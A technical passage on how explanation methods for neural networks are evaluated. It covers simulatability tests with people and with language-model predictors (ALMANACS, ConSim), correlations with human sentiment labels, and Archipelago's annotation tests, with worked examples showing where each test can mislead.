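Hase and Bansal didn't test CD, ACD or IG, but a tester could adapt the counterfactual design to group scores. For a pair of features, participants would predict the output with the first feature masked, with the second masked and with both masked. When the AND neuron has both features on, its build-up scores are 0, 0 and 1, and a participant can work out from them that the output is 0 in all three masked cases. CD's scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 wrongly suggest an output of 0.5 when one feature is masked.

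A formula could make the same predictions from the scores without a participant, as in the masking tests. For judging faithfulness alone, the formula is better because participants can get tired or forget. Participants are needed to find out whether readers understand what a group score means, for example whether they mistakenly add a pair's score to its members' scores.

### Language models as simulated users

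Controlled studies with people, such as *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* by Colin and colleagues (2022), are expensive and hard to scale, so some researchers use a language model in place of human participants. In the *ALMANACS* benchmark (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), a language model predicts another model's answers to yes-or-no questions. The test questions differ systematically from the ones that come with explanations, so the predictor can't succeed just by finding similar examples.

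The benchmark paper also notes that an explanation can help the predictor even if the method that produced it uses no information about the model's internals. If the model usually answers correctly, any text that helps the predictor find the correct answer will also help it predict the model's answer.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found this problem in ConSim, a test some of them had published a year earlier. ConSim gives a language model 20 texts with a classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and asks it to predict the classifier's output for 20 more. Half of the classifier's predictions are wrong, so always giving the true label would score 0.5.

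On several datasets, the simulators scored above 0.7 when they saw only a description of the task and the names of the classes. To reach 0.7, a simulator that gets every correct prediction right must also match 40% of the classifier's errors:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

It can do this without any information about the classifier, presumably because the same texts mislead both models. Adding explanations changed the scores only a little, whether they were word attributions, written reasons or descriptions of the concepts a classifier had learned. Scores rose slightly for three of the four simulators and fell for Llama-3.1-8B.

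Poché and colleagues give an example in which the quality of the explanation made no difference to the score. The classifier had to distinguish dentists, physicians and surgeons. One method described the dentist concept with words like "Dentistry" and "teeth", and another used words like "Professor" and "Faculty", but both had an average score of 0.712.

ConSim tries to prevent this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1". The simulator must then learn what each label stands for from the examples and explanations, but an explanation can reveal this. Poché and colleagues added a baseline that explained each prediction only by naming the predicted class, and it outscored all the other concept methods. Attributions could reveal the same information, since a high score for "scalpel" would suggest that "Class_1" means surgeons.

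They recommend including a baseline that deliberately leaks the label, using several simulators, testing more of the classifier's errors and choosing tasks that the simulator can't easily solve by itself. Someone testing attribution methods could also give the simulator explanations of a different classifier as a control. If these help as much as the real ones, the gain doesn't come from information about the classifier under test.

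The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so larger models might use explanations better. The experiments also left out attribution methods that depend on a network's architecture, such as CD. Poché and colleagues report that Hong and Roth (2026) found a model's own written reasoning helped counterfactual prediction more than attributions put into words did. Written reasoning can also reveal a task's answer, so that comparison needs the same controls.

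### Matching human labels

Human labels allow a much larger comparison without a survey. Jin and colleagues used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, in which people rated the sentiment of every phrase in the sentences' parse trees. They correlated these ratings with each method's phrase scores. For single words, they followed the original CD study and used the weights of a simple linear model instead of human ratings.

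| Method | BERT, words | BERT, phrases | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| ACD | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Occlusion | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Feeding only the phrase | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| GradSHAP | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| SCD | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| SOC | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

The phrases came from the parse tree rather than ACD's merging procedure, so the ACD row tests only the newer CD rules. CD's agreement with people depends strongly on the network and on the version of the rules. CD did worst on BERT's phrases, but on the LSTM, the architecture it was invented for, it did about as well as occlusion. The newer rules did slightly better than the original ones on BERT and much worse on the LSTM.

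These correlations are a weak test of whether a method captures interactions. Suppose readers rate five phrases +1 and five −1, and only one phrase, "not good", contains an interaction. A method that ignores "not" scores this phrase +1 and gets the other nine right, so its correlation with the ratings is still 0.82. GradSHAP's results are consistent with this example. Like IG, it scores a phrase by adding up the scores of its words, so its surplus is always 0, yet it matched SCD on BERT's phrases.

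The same calculation shows how far a faithful method's correlation can fall when the network is flawed. For the earlier network that never learned what "not" does, the correct score for "not good" is +1, so a faithful method gets a correlation of 0.82. A method that falsely reported −1 would get a correlation of 1. A correlation of 0.82 could therefore result from an error in either the network or the explanation.

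Jin and colleagues provide a real example, though they ran the experiment for another purpose. They trained an LSTM on the usual sentences and also on single words with the wrong labels, so the network learned to classify a positive word as negative when the word appeared alone. It still classified sentences as accurately as before. With this network, the correlations for the method that feeds only the phrase fell from 0.68 to −0.38 for words and from 0.56 to 0.09 for phrases. SOC and SCD stayed above 0.60 and 0.55.

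They conclude that feeding a network isolated phrases can be misleading, since networks may respond strangely to fragments. That is a fair warning for anyone who wants to know what a word does in a sentence. But the method accurately measured how this network responds to a word alone, and it scored lower because those responses differed from people's judgments.

For the ordinary BERT, SOC's phrase scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the ratings, compared with 0.49 for the network's own outputs for the isolated phrases. SOC is meant to measure a phrase's average effect in a sentence, so its scores can differ from those outputs without being wrong. Testing whether it measures that effect correctly would require comparing its scores with further runs of BERT instead of with the ratings.

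Another problem with the word test is that its answer key comes from a different model, a linear one that gives each word one fixed weight. BERT can use "funny" differently in "funny moments" and "not even funny", so an explanation that correctly reflected this difference would agree less with the linear weights.

### The annotation tests of Archipelago

Tsang and colleagues used the same two correlations for ArchAttribute, the part of Archipelago that gives each group its build-up score. They also ran a test on images, in which the network ResNet152 classified photographs that people had divided into labelled regions. A method did well if it gave higher scores to regions that people had labelled with the network's predicted class.

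| Method | BERT, words | BERT, phrases | Image regions (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| IG | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.17 | −0.02 | 0.53 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| SCD | 0.71 | 0.74 | – |
| SOC | 0.77 | 0.79 | – |
| ArchAttribute | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

ArchAttribute did best on all three measures. Tsang and colleagues present this as evidence that its scores are more interpretable, which is a claim about plausibility. They didn't test CD or ACD.

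The poor phrase results for the two Shapley indices don't show that the indices are wrong, because a correct interaction score can have the opposite sign from the label. Two negative words can have a positive interaction effect, as in the earlier example of "bad" and "awful". The indices were too slow for longer phrases, and Tsang and colleagues ran them only on pairs, so the table compares methods on different phrases.

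Tsang and colleagues' correlations are also higher than Jin and colleagues' because they cover only the top and bottom 10% of each method's scores. If scores and labels follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.41, as Jin and colleagues found for occlusion on BERT's phrases, keeping only these extremes raises the correlation to 0.63, close to the 0.64 that Tsang and colleagues measured. They report similar performance at other cut-offs, so selecting the extremes may not change which method does best, but the two studies' correlations aren't comparable.

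The image test penalises faithful explanations when a network relies on an object's surroundings. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, ACD's scores suggested that a network recognised a hockey puck partly by the player's skates. Suppose an image has four regions, and the network relies most on the skates, then on the puck, and not at all on the stick or the ice. A faithful method ranks the puck second, above two of the other three regions, for an AUC of 0.67. A method that wrongly ranked the puck first would get an AUC of 1. The tester would have to mask the skates and run the network again to find out which explanation is right.
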